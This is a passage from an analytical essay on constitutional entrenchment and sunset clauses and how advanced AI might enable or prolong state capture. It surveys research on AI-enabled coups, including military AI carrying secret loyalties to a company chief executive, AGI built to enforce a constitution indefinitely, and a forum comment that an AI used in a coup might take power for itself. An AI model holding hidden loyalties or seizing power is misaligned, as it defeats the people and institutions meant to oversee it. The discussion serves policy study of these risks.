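The fallback rules gave the National Party little prospect of keeping its privileges by blocking the new text. If a draft had majority support but not two thirds, a panel of experts would suggest changes. If that failed, a simple majority could put a draft to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent. If voters rejected it, a newly elected assembly could adopt a constitution with 60 per cent of its members. In an assembly like the first one, that would have been 294 votes, which the ANC had by itself. By refusing to agree, the minority would therefore probably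 have lost its influence.

The assembly adopted a constitution without permanent power-sharing in May 1996, and the National Party left the government the following month. The interim constitution had listed 34 principles that the permanent text had to respect, and the Constitutional Court sent the first version back in September 1996 because it did not comply with all of them. South Africa thus let the old rulers' right to cabinet posts expire but kept basic rights that any minority could use.

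Varol argues that temporary terms make agreement easier because opponents fear them less and supporters hope to have the votes to renew them later. This fits the ANC's acceptance of power-sharing reasonably well. But the sunset clause did not affect the wealth that white South Africans had accumulated under apartheid, and both the interim and final constitutions protected property.

Thailand's junta-appointed senators also had five years in which to vote on the prime minister. Because Thailand's House serves for four years, that period covered two elections, and the senators could vote for the coup leader in 2019 and against Pita in July 2023. In South Africa, where parliament serves for five years, the same period covered only one parliament. A four-year limit in Thailand would have ended the senators' power in May 2023, two months before the vote on Pita. Counting expired laws would still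 make the Thai clause a success, because the senators' power expired on schedule in 2024.

The senators also confirmed judges and members of the independent agencies, who serve for seven years, so an official confirmed in early 2024 could stay until 2031. The Constitutional Court, some of whose judges those senators had confirmed, dissolved Pita's party in August 2024, after the five-year clause had lapsed. The sunset did not apply to these officials' terms or to the Senate's veto over constitutional amendments.

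The comparison suggests limiting such powers to a number of elections rather than a number of years, and ending the terms of officials appointed under them at about the same time. These limits would not prevent what Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. A government that has used its protected years to weaken unions or buy newspapers keeps those advantages after the powers expire.

### Scheduled votes on a new constitution

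Varol counts twelve American states that regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. If voters say no, the existing constitution continues, so supporters of the old rules need only win the vote or ignore it. Varol therefore goes too far in treating these as constitutions with expiry dates.

New York's 1846 constitution introduced a vote every twenty years on whether to hold a constitutional convention. Voters said yes in 1866, 1886 and 1936, and no in 1916. The 1886 vote was overwhelmingly in favour, but disputes between the governor and the legislature delayed the convention until 1894, and the constitution it wrote put off the next scheduled vote until 1916. Voters have rejected a convention at every scheduled vote since 1936, narrowly in 1957, then with about 60 per cent opposed in 1977, 63 per cent in 1997 and 83 per cent in 2017.

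New Yorkers who voted against conventions may still have wanted to change their constitution. A convention can reopen every clause, so people may vote against holding one to protect a clause they value. In 2017, unions feared for public pensions and environmental groups for the protection of state forests.

A scheduled vote would be more useful where a minority in the legislature prevents reform. Chile's October 2020 referendum needed the consent of the right-wing parties, but a vote required by the constitution every ten or twenty years would not have. The result would also have to oblige the legislature to act, which Thailand's February 2026 referendum did not do. But a departing regime is unlikely to write such a clause, so it would usually have to come from a negotiated constitution.

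### When protective rules expire

Sunset clauses are dangerous in rules that restrain a government, because a party trying to capture the state can let those rules expire. The party would have to repeal a permanent rule in public, and a court may strike down the repeal, but a court can hardly order a legislature to pass a law renewing a rule that has expired.

The United States lost a check on its executive through a sunset clause. After Watergate, Congress passed a law providing for independent counsels to investigate senior officials. The law was initially set to expire after five years. Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse in 1999, after investigations had damaged both parties. There were reasonable objections to the law, so its end was not an example of capture. But a party that feared investigation could also have let the law expire to protect itself.

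Protective rules can survive repeated renewals when both parties support them. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 included a temporary requirement that places with a history of discrimination get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed this requirement four times, most recently in 2006. The Supreme Court disabled it in 2013 by striking down the formula that determined which places it covered. But parties are unlikely to agree so broadly when one of them is trying to capture the state.

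A sunset clause makes the most difference to a party that is strong but short of the repeal threshold. In the chamber of 200, a party with 134 seats could abolish the election commission without a sunset. A party with 67 to 133 seats could not repeal it, but if renewal took two thirds, the party could end the commission by voting against renewal. Sunset clauses therefore suit emergency powers and reserved seats much better than independent courts or election commissions.

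Another option is to let the threshold expire but keep the rule. Varol suggests that constitution-writers could lower the amendment threshold after a set time. The US constitution did something similar when it prohibited amendments to its slave-trade clause before 1808 and allowed them in the usual way afterward. Under this design, the election commission would continue after the deadline, and 67 members could no longer end it by doing nothing. But 101 members could repeal it, so a captor with a bare majority would still benefit.

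The same design might have helped Hungary. If the two-thirds requirement for changing each cardinal law had lapsed after ten years, an ordinary majority could have repealed many of the 2011 laws before the 2026 election. But Fidesz held two thirds of the seats again from 2018, so it could have passed the same laws again in 2020 and renewed the requirement for another ten years. Preventing this would have required a constitutional limit on how often a party could renew the requirement, but Fidesz also had enough votes to amend the constitution.

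## How would advanced AI change the ways a captured order ends?

Fidesz could renew its two-thirds laws only until enough voters chose another party. The orders in Chile, Hungary, Thailand and Myanmar all depended on many people, including voters, allied politicians, judges, soldiers and the workers who kept the economy running. Most of the openings began when some of these people withdrew their support. Advanced AI could change this if it did the work that rulers now need people to do.

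No faction is known to have captured a state using AI. The evidence on how regimes end comes from history, so claims about how AI would change this are conjecture, though some are better argued than others.

### Three routes to AI-enabled capture

The best-known account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper's main argument is that seizing a country now requires many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. A summary of Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, gives economic production and military service as examples of this cooperation and describes three routes to seizing power.

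The first is a military coup, in which plotters subvert the existing armed forces. A general who attempts this today has to win over other officers or at least keep them passive, and Myanmar's army needed soldiers willing to detain an elected president. If AI systems operated most of the drones, vehicles and communications, a plotter who controlled those systems might need only a few officers.

In the second route, which Davidson calls self-built hard power, a private group develops its own AI-controlled armed forces. This looks like the hardest route, because the group would need factories and materials as well as software, and would have to hide them from a government that already has an army.

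The third route is autocratisation, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This is the closest to what Fidesz did, but Fidesz had to find loyal people for hundreds of posts, and in any country some appointees turn out less loyal than expected. A government with capable AI could use it to replace officials who objected to orders instead of persuading them. This route probably needs the least new technology, since governments already have the legal power to automate much of their own work.

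All three routes depend on whom the AI obeys. A system has an overt loyalty if its makers openly build it to follow one leader, even against the law. It has a secret loyalty if someone inserts a hidden objective during development. A defence ministry might, for example, buy a system that passed every test but would obey the manufacturer's chief executive in a crisis. *Here Are The Pathways* describes one proposed safeguard, auditing AI systems for hidden objectives. If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, fewer people would see how each new system was made, and a secret loyalty might pass from one generation to the next.

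*Here Are The Pathways* calls the threat convincing but newly formulated, with "little empirical work" behind it. That is fair, since the three routes are logically possible and fit what historians know about coups, but nobody can yet estimate how likely they are.

### What rulers need from people

Captured orders have opened in at least five ways, and each depended on different people:

| What opened the order | Example | Whose cooperation mattered |
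|---|---|---|
| Electoral defeat | Pinochet in 1988, Fidesz in 2026 | Voters, and the officials who counted their votes |
| Defection by elites | Chile's right-wing parties in 2005 | Legislators who had gained from the old rules |
| Mass protest | Chile in 2019 | Workers, police and people willing to demonstrate |
| Refusal by officials | Chile's Constitutional Tribunal before the 1988 plebiscite | Judges whom the regime itself had chosen |
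| Foreign pressure | Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 | Foreign police and courts |

In elections, AI could write more messages tailored to individual voters than any party could pay human canvassers to deliver. A governing party would gain most if it could also use the state's records of jobs, benefits and debts. But the opposition can use similar tools, and may gain more from them if the governing party already controls the newspapers and television stations. The effect depends largely on whether one side has a better system or controls the platforms that carry the messages.

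In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list election manipulation among the AI risks that many people thought were imminent but that had not materialised. Fidesz's defeat seven months later is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about the future because the greater danger is an AI system that only the government can use.

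**Defection.** AI can't cast a legislator's vote, so a faction that governs through a legislature would still need human allies there, but it might need fewer elsewhere. Rulers usually have to stay on good terms with the people who run the tax office, the state companies and the army, because they are hard to replace. If AI could do their work, a ruler could dismiss anyone he suspected of disloyalty.

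AI surveillance of messages and payments might also expose defectors before there were enough of them to protect one another. In the model by Albertus and his co-authors, hesitant legislators back a reform after learning that it is more popular than they believed. Where people hide their views, challengers might use AI to measure public opinion more accurately, while a government might use it to fake signs of support.

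Protest can help end a captured order because strikes stop production and reduce tax revenue, and because police officers may refuse to use force against crowds that include their neighbours. If machines produced most of a country's income, a general strike would cost its rulers much less, and automated police would have no personal ties to the protesters. AI could help protesters organise, translate and document abuses, but this would not replace the bargaining power that workers had lost. Workers would lose that power gradually, because strikes remain effective as long as ports, hospitals and power stations need human staff.

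**Refusal.** Human officials decide separately, while copies of one AI system tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs all 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system replace them, and the copies all make the same decision with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the coup succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

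Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are less independent than this and the true difference would be smaller. The same correlation could protect a constitution. If developers trained the system to refuse unlawful orders and it did so 99 per cent of the time, the coup would almost always fail, even if every human officer supported it. How military AI is trained and tested would then matter about as much as the loyalty of the officer corps does now. A faction that already controls the government would have considerable influence over that training and testing.

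**Foreign pressure.** A country that could use AI to produce more of what it needed would have less to fear from sanctions. Military AI might also protect a captured government from outside intervention by making borders easier to defend. But most countries do not make their own advanced chips or leading AI systems. A government that had replaced its officials with a foreign company's AI could lose much of its administration if the company or its home country cut off the service. For a country of Hungary's size, AI might therefore increase foreign influence.

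Across all five, AI helps the incumbent most when the incumbent alone has access to it and when it replaces people who could have refused to cooperate. Challengers gain most when AI is widely available and helps them communicate. Laws on who may use the most capable systems could therefore affect a regime's survival as much as its voting rules do.

### Could a captured order last indefinitely?

Even if AI closed some of these openings, a regime would normally still weaken as its generals retired and its supporters died. Several authors think advanced AI could stop this decline.

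The fullest argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a still hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper calls a feature of society "locked in" from a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may still change, but only within a narrower range.

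The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the text. The AGI might run the country itself, or all police and military AI might obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI.
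3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the systems in use, which keep learning, have not drifted from their original goals.

The last step would matter most for the constitutions of Chile and Hungary. Courts change as new judges replace those who retire, and Tisza sped this up with a retirement age. An AGI that guarded Hungary's 2011 constitution would not retire. MacAskill compares consulting the original system to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US constitution means.

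But the result would depend on what the constitution said. If it let 133 members amend it, an AGI that enforced it faithfully would have had to accept the Seventeenth Amendment. To prevent this, the captors would first need to remove the amendment procedure or write one that their opponents could never satisfy, as Myanmar's army did. AGI enforcement could also protect fair elections. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might yet make some of their values last for an extremely long time, if AGI-enforced institutions are one day based on liberal ideas.

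He also describes more distant possibilities, in which rulers might live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine that stops ageing. Most of a future population might be AI systems, which rulers could design to favour the regime. The regime would not need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel. These ideas depend on technology that does not exist, so they have little bearing on any present government.

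His argument about timing is more relevant to an ordinary captured state. He thinks a government might achieve "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period in power to secure a longer one. It might secure ten years, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control existed.

If a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting 200 years is about 12 per cent, and its chance of lasting 1,270 years is roughly one in 650,000. If it instead has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of MacAskill's stages, and the first stage lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it needs to complete only seven stages to last 1,270 years. Its chance of doing so is about 48 per cent.

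Even so, the government's chance of survival keeps falling towards zero as the stages go by. It has a good chance of lasting for ever only if its power also makes each stage safer than the one before. If the risk of failure started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, the chance of permanent survival would be about 81 per cent.

In August 2025, MacAskill listed Hungary among countries whose leaders had recently succeeded in entrenching and extending their power. Eight months later, Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, lost power under electoral rules it had written. MacAskill had not claimed that Fidesz's power would be permanent, but the case shows that a party can repeatedly succeed in entrenching itself without becoming any more secure.

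In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this century may decide the far future. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled part of that gap, but the system it describes has not been built and so could not be tested.

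A captor would also have to trust the AI completely. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, points out that someone who seizes power this way can't easily use people to keep the AI under control, because the plan depends on doing without them. The AI might then take power for itself. The comment adds that a successful human coup would suggest that the AI was doing what its users wanted, since it handed power back to them. The risk of losing power to the AI might deter a careful ruler, but it would have less effect on one who expected to lose everything at the next election, and it would not protect the public if the ruler went ahead.

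### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control of their institutions without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

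They compare their scenario with one that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, in which competition pushes institutions to automate their work because it makes them faster. Automated institutions also prefer to deal with each other because those deals are faster. A company that kept human managers would lose business, even if its owners, staff and customers all preferred them. No single decision looks like a transfer of power. In Critch and Russell's version, automated industries eventually sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out.

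The early stages matter more here. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending. If households refuse to pay, it loses most of its income. If it later gets 80 per cent from a few highly automated companies, the same refusal threatens only a fifth of its income, and the companies gain most of the bargaining power. This shift requires no change to the constitution, the electoral law or citizens' votes.

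This is closer to what Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment than to capture in the strict sense. No faction needs to control the state for ordinary policies and business decisions to limit what a later majority can do. A party like Tisza could win two thirds of the seats and repeal every cardinal law, yet still depend on automated tax and pension systems that no official fully understood. A faction could also exploit the process by encouraging automation where people had the most power to resist it and leaving the rest to competition.

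*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful because mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt investment in AI long before people lost their influence, and voters could demand limits while their votes still counted. But a government that relied on AI to stay in power would have a strong reason to keep funding it through such a crisis.

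### The sceptical case

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society as quickly as most of these arguments require. They treat it as a "normal technology", comparable to earlier general-purpose inventions. In their view, companies must first turn a powerful model into useful products, and organisations must then change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether products based on it are useful. If they are right, armies and ministries will take many years to replace their people with AI, and the public will have time to object.

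The two also reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic decides its social effects. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make the related complaint that popular books on AGI treat it less as a technology than as an alchemist's solvent for human institutions. The criticism applies to any scenario in which courts, parties and armies simply give way once AI is good enough. Myanmar's army and Chile's Congress responded differently to pressure, and there is no reason to expect them to respond identically to AI.

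Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that AI will bring rapid change, but they still count concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarianism among the risks of normal AI. They think these risks deserve more attention if AI is normal. Their view is therefore compatible with slow autocratisation. It is much harder to reconcile with a sudden coup by a small group, or with an AGI that enforces a constitution for ever.

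Their critics mostly dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show that AI is continuous with past inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that people could still earn a living with their brains when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they would do once machines replaced brains too. It also reads Narayanan as expecting something like AGI within a few decades. If that reading is correct, the two sides disagree mainly about how much time institutions will have to adapt and whether a few decades would be enough.

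The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for a captured state. A faction needs AI only in the few places where people could stop the faction, such as the police, the army's communications and the offices that count votes. A government can order these bodies to adopt a system that no private company would buy. But mistakes there would also be the most dangerous to the faction, which might not recover if its army failed once during a coup. Caution could therefore slow adoption even among people who badly want to replace their officers.

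Narayanan also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligent AI would concentrate power in companies and governments, and he prefers measures that help society withstand harm. The warning matters most in a country that one faction already controls. If the law lets only a few licensed companies and agencies use the most capable AI, criminals will find it harder to misuse it, but whoever grants the licences can also deny them to the opposition.

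## Would a supermajority rule against AI-enabled capture protect the captors?

A law on who may command advanced AI gives little protection if the next government can repeal it by an ordinary vote, so its supporters have good reason to want a supermajority threshold. But a threshold protects any law it covers. If a faction has already put its own people in command of the government's AI, requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament to remove them would help the faction keep control.

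### A two-thirds rule for government AI

Suppose a parliament of 200 elected members bars any one person from commanding an AI system that the army, police, tax office or election authority uses. Every major order needs the consent of two officials from separate institutions. A commission of seven keeps the records, inspects the systems and decides whether an order was lawful. Changing or repealing the rule takes two thirds of all members, or 134 votes, so 67 members can keep it in force.

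The supermajority requirement also has to cover its own repeal, which Chile's drafters at first overlooked. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. Unless the two-thirds requirement also applies to its own repeal, a later majority could repeal it by an ordinary vote and then lift the ban.

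Posner and Vermeule think American legislatures should be free to bind their successors in this way, although courts and scholars have generally held that they may not. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend the traditional view, partly because Congress could otherwise pass what amount to constitutional amendments by simple majority. Where that view prevails, the AI rule's threshold would bind later legislatures only if the rule were in the constitution.

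### Proposals from 2026

The closest real proposal in substance is an ordinary American bill, the AI Guardrails Act. According to Senator Slotkin's office in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), it would explicitly prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and require a human to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports that the bill followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, was drafting similar legislation in March. If passed, either law could be repealed by a later Congress like any other.

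The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He accepts that mass surveillance is already illegal under the US constitution, but thinks AI may create situations that existing law was not written to handle.

Greece has begun to amend its constitution. Associated Press' *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* reports that the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented a constitutional article on AI as a way to protect future generations. The article would require AI to serve individual freedom and the prosperity of society, to limit its risks and use its advantages. On 16 September it won 161 votes, with 95 against and 37 voting "present", according to the news site Newsbeast.

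Two successive parliaments have to approve a Greek constitutional amendment, with an election between them. An amendment that wins at least 180 of the 300 votes in the first parliament needs only 151 in the second, and otherwise it needs 180, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. None of the government's proposals reached 180 in September, the broadcaster Skai reports, so the AI article will need 180 votes in the parliament due to be elected in spring 2027. The article would have had 198 votes with the support of members who voted "present". Those members left open whether they would support it later, and the next parliament will have different members.

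In March, a bipartisan group in Minnesota proposed asking voters whether the state constitution should deny AI the right to free speech. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a sponsor's concern that technology companies would use free speech as a defence when their chatbots harm children.

None of these proposals would make command of the government's AI subject to a two-thirds vote. But the Greek and Minnesotan texts would give judges a short constitutional sentence about AI to interpret for decades.

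### Before, during or after capture

The threshold works best if parliament adopts the rule before any faction has captured the state. A would-be captor with 134 seats can still repeal the rule, but one with 110 is 24 votes short. It has to bargain with its opponents, win a landslide or break the law openly, and an open breach gives judges, officers and voters a clear reason to resist.

The rule can also fail without repeal. Posner and Vermeule note that parliament could get around their bicycle ban by redefining bicycles, telling the park police to concentrate on litter, or closing the park and reopening it as a recreational area. A government could likewise reclassify an AI system as "decision support", buy the same service from a contractor, or underfund the commission. Posner and Vermeule are not very worried by such tricks, because courts already have to recognise disguised breaches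 of the constitution and tax law. That is a fair answer as long as the judges are independent. The threshold also does nothing against a military coup or a secret loyalty in the software, since neither requires a vote in parliament.

Now suppose the faction controls the ministries and holds 134 seats. It can adopt the same rule, then choose both officials and all seven commissioners for long terms. While it governs, the rule barely constrains it, because its own appointees give the required consent. If it later falls to 80 seats, it can still block repeal, because a new government with 120 seats would be 14 votes short. That government would need the consent of the faction's appointees to redirect an automated police system or switch it off.

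A rule that starts out fair can also end up protecting captors. Four parties might adopt it together with 160 votes and choose respected commissioners, but let an ordinary majority fill later vacancies. If one seat falls vacant each year, a faction with 101 members can appoint four of the seven commissioners within one four-year parliament. The faction then doesn't need to repeal the rule, because its appointees control the commission and approve its orders. Once the faction loses office, the supermajority threshold protects that commission from the next majority.

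| When parliament entrenched the rule | The faction in power with 110 seats | The faction in opposition with 80 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Before any capture | Cannot repeal the rule, so has to evade or break it | Benefits from a check on the new government |
| When the faction already controlled the state | Commands the AI lawfully through its appointees | Blocks repeal and keeps its appointees |
| Fairly, but the faction later took over the commission | Gets its orders approved | Blocks reform of the commission |

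Longer terms would slow such a takeover. If a seat fell vacant only every two years, the faction would need eight years to make four appointments, and a later government that wanted an honest commission would need just as long. Requiring a two-thirds vote for each appointment would stop a bare majority from filling the seats alone, though 67 members could then keep them empty.

### How much risk of capture is too much?

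A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows what the decision to entrench depends on. Let p be the chance that the body adopting the rule is captured already or will be later. Let B be the harm that the rule averts if the body stays free, and L the harm from shielding the captors if it does not. Entrenchment does more good than harm if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which gives:

entrench only if p < B/(B + L)

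If B is 20 and L is 60, the limit is 20/80, or 25 per cent. A parliament would then need to be more than 75 per cent confident that no faction controls it or will come to control it. The limit falls quickly as L grows:

| Harm from shielding captors (L), with B at 20 | Highest acceptable chance of capture |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 180 | 10% |
| 380 | 5% |

Because p includes later capture, it rises the longer the rule lasts. A 1 per cent chance of capture each year adds up to less than 10 per cent over ten years, but to about 26 per cent over 30 years, which is above the limit in the main example.

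Nobody can measure p with much confidence. In 2011 Fidesz would have put it near zero for Hungary, and its opponents would have put it near 100 per cent. The parliament that adopts the rule also estimates p, and a captured parliament is unlikely to admit that it is captured. AI makes p harder to estimate, because legislators can count a rival's seats but may not know whom a defence system would obey in a crisis.

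B and p are also related, because a country in serious danger of capture has the most to gain from a rule that works and the most reason to fear that the wrong people will end up applying it. Whether the rule would help therefore depends heavily on who applies it, not just on how serious the danger is.

AI may raise L by weakening the usual remedy for an entrenched bad law, which is to wait until its defenders retire or lose their seats. Captors who keep control of automated police or tax systems need fewer allies, so each extra year that a threshold protects them could do more damage. But AI also makes capture itself worse, which raises B, the value of preventing it. If B and L both triple, to 60 and 180, the limit is still 25 per cent.

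The case for caution grows only if L rises faster than B. That increase seems most likely when a faction can still lose elections but keeps control of some systems through protected appointees. A faction with enough AI-controlled force to ignore elections would hardly need a two-thirds rule, so the rule would add little to the harm.

### Should repeal be hard or easy?

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) gives the best general argument for making repeal hard. Gilbert points out that everyone has to adjust when a law changes, including those who opposed the change. Suppose 60 people each gain 5 from a new law, 40 each lose 4, and everyone loses another 2 in adjusting. The 60 each gain 3 overall, so they vote for the law and gain 180 in total. The 40 each lose 6, or 240 in total. Majority rule has made the group worse off, even though nobody voted out of passion and the minority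 did not feel more strongly than the majority. If the two sides could bargain easily, the 40 would pay the 60 to keep the old law. Where they cannot, Gilbert regards entrenchment as the second-best solution.

Posner and Vermeule add that entrenchment makes promises believable. In their simplest example, a lender may charge a government less if a future government would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Similarly, an opposition party might accept AI in policing only if it trusted that the next government could not remove the limits on its use. Americans already protect free speech this way. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* observes that a large enough supermajority could repeal even constitutional rights that look absolute.

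This defence does not fully cover AI-enabled capture, because Posner and Vermeule expressly exclude the entrenchment of officials against challengers, for example through rigged electoral rules or limits on political speech. The public gains nothing from a captor's promise never to give up command of the police, unlike a lender, who has reason to value a government's promise to repay.

Versteeg and Zackin make the strongest case for easy change. Drawing on democracies' national constitutions and American state constitutions, they dispute the common view that a constitution's main purpose is to entrench broad principles. They argue that specific, frequently updated text can place tighter limits on the officials who interpret and apply it. This argument clearly applies to AI. If the commission finds that a ministry has avoided the rule by calling its system "decision support", an ordinary majority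 could close the loophole within weeks. Under a two-thirds rule, 67 members could keep it open.

Gilbert's argument also weakens when laws go out of date. Some costs of changing a law don't depend on the size of the change. When the sales tax rises, for instance, every shop has to reprogram its tills. Such costs are a reason to wait and then make one major change, but entrenchment tends to allow only minor ones. A rule that named particular AI techniques in 2026 could need a complete rewrite within a few years, when two thirds could agree only on a small correction.

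The two sides are easier to reconcile than they look. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, recommend making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and giving a few core provisions stronger protection. For AI, parliament could entrench the ban on one-person command and leave technical standards to ordinary law. The definition of an AI system is harder to place in either tier. If an ordinary majority may narrow it, a captor can narrow it until the ban covers nothing. Even if a majority may only widen it, a departing captor could extend the double-consent rule to every computer in the tax office and paralyse the next government.

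### Who has to agree to the rule?

In their theory of symmetric entrenchment, Rappaport and McGinnis strongly presume that an entrenched rule is desirable only if it passed by the same majority needed to repeal it. They reason that having to find a supermajority improves the quality of a rule, which compensates for the danger of making it hard to repeal. Chile's last-minute education law would fail this test because the junta passed it alone, but replacing it took four sevenths of Congress. The AI rule would also fail if a parliament adopted it with 101 votes but required 134 to repeal it.

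Several American states have been considering changes that would fail this test. *Some states will ask voters to make it harder to pass constitutional amendments* (Lopez, 2026) describes ballot measures that would raise the thresholds for amending state constitutions. The toughest, in Missouri, needs only a simple statewide majority to pass. It would require citizens' amendments to win in all eight districts instead of statewide (Associated Press, *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments*, 2026). If turnout were equal across the districts, about 6 per cent of the state's voters could then block an amendment by casting half of the votes in one district.

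Ohio voters rejected a proposal in 2023 to require 60 per cent of the vote for constitutional amendments. WVXU's *GOP senator wants another crack at making it harder to amend Ohio's constitution* (2026) reports that a senior Republican senator wants to try again. When he said so in April, volunteers were collecting signatures for an amendment to ban large data centres. Nothing suggests he had data centres in mind, but a 60 per cent threshold would help their owners by making such a ban harder to pass.

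Hungary's 2011 constitution is a much harder case for symmetric entrenchment because it formally meets the requirement. Fidesz and its ally adopted it with more than two thirds of the seats, and changing it took two thirds. But they had won those seats with 53 per cent of the vote and did not need to persuade anyone outside their own ranks. A supermajority improves a rule only if its members have different interests, and we can't tell whether they do from the number of seats.

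Two additions would repair the test. Parliament could entrench a rule only if the parties supporting it had won two thirds of the popular vote, or only if a set share of opposition members agreed. Thailand already requires the agreement of a fifth of opposition members to amend its constitution. Fidesz would have failed the first requirement by about 14 percentage points, and the second because no opposition party voted for the text. The second requirement is easier to evade, since a captor may be able to bribe enough opposition members or create a friendly opposition party.

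Requiring more agreement also lets a minority block good rules. Star Tribune gives two American examples. An anti-lynching bill passed the House of Representatives by 230 votes to 119 in 1922, but southern senators blocked it with a filibuster, and Congress took a century to pass such a law. The Equal Rights Amendment won the support of 35 state legislatures within five years but failed because it needed 38. A party that hoped to misuse the government's AI could block a symmetric rule with 67 of the 200 seats. Parliament should therefore be able to pass the restriction immediately by ordinary majority and add the threshold only when it has the wider agreement.

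### Limits on power, and the votes that can lift them

The content of the rule matters as much as the majority behind it. An entrenched rule is safest if it restrains whoever governs, because captors who lose office can then use it to protect little of their own power. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as calling for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", including the actors that a democracy considers good. A ban on domestic mass surveillance meets this standard, but a clause that gives command to a named council does not, even if the council's members are admirable when parliament creates it.

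The AI Guardrails Act contains both kinds. Besides its ban on surveillance, MeriTalk reports, it would ensure that only the commander-in-chief can decide to launch nuclear weapons. This is meant to exclude machines, which almost everyone would support. But if the provision were entrenched, it would also prevent an ordinary majority from requiring a second human signature. The wording "No machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" would exclude machines without protecting the commander-in-chief's sole authority.

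The Greek constitutional article on AI restrains power only vaguely. It sets a duty to serve freedom and prosperity, and a captured court could find that the government's surveillance serves both. An essay in To Vima argues that constitutions exist to structure power, constrain authority and protect citizens, and that Greece's provision on AI should do the same. Critics of Minnesota's proposal say that it could apply to people who use AI to write and publish, so a government could use it to silence them while obeying the text.

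The simplest remedy that deals with the vote on repeal is to exclude appointed members from the count. This would have removed the army's guaranteed veto in Myanmar, but it would have changed nothing in Hungary, where every member was elected.

If 101 members of parliament want to repeal the AI rule but lack the 134 votes they need, they could put the question to a referendum. Then 67 members could delay repeal but not block it permanently. However, a captor with 101 seats could also call a referendum and use state television and AI-written propaganda to help win it. Requiring an election between the parliamentary vote and the referendum would give opponents another chance to stop the captor, but it would also delay an honest government's repairs.

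Letting the supermajority threshold expire, while the restriction itself stays in force as ordinary law, limits the damage from a wrong guess about p. Renewing the threshold should require the same broad agreement as adopting it did, because otherwise a faction that won a landslide could extend its own veto.

| Remedy | If parliament is still free | If captors write the rule | If captors take over a fair rule |
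|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority for adoption as for repeal | A minority may block a good rule | Stops captors with fewer than 134 seats | No effect |
| Consent from part of the opposition | The opposition may block a good rule | Stops most one-party rules | No effect |
| Limits on power, with no named office-holders | Restrains every government | Leaves captors less to protect | Leaves the commission fewer favours to grant |
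| No appointed members in the count | Little effect | Removes guaranteed blocking votes | Little effect |
| Repeal by a majority and a referendum | A captor might win the referendum | Gives successors a way out | Lets successors replace the commission |
| Threshold lapses after ten years | Protection weakens on a known date | The captors' veto ends | The captors' veto ends |

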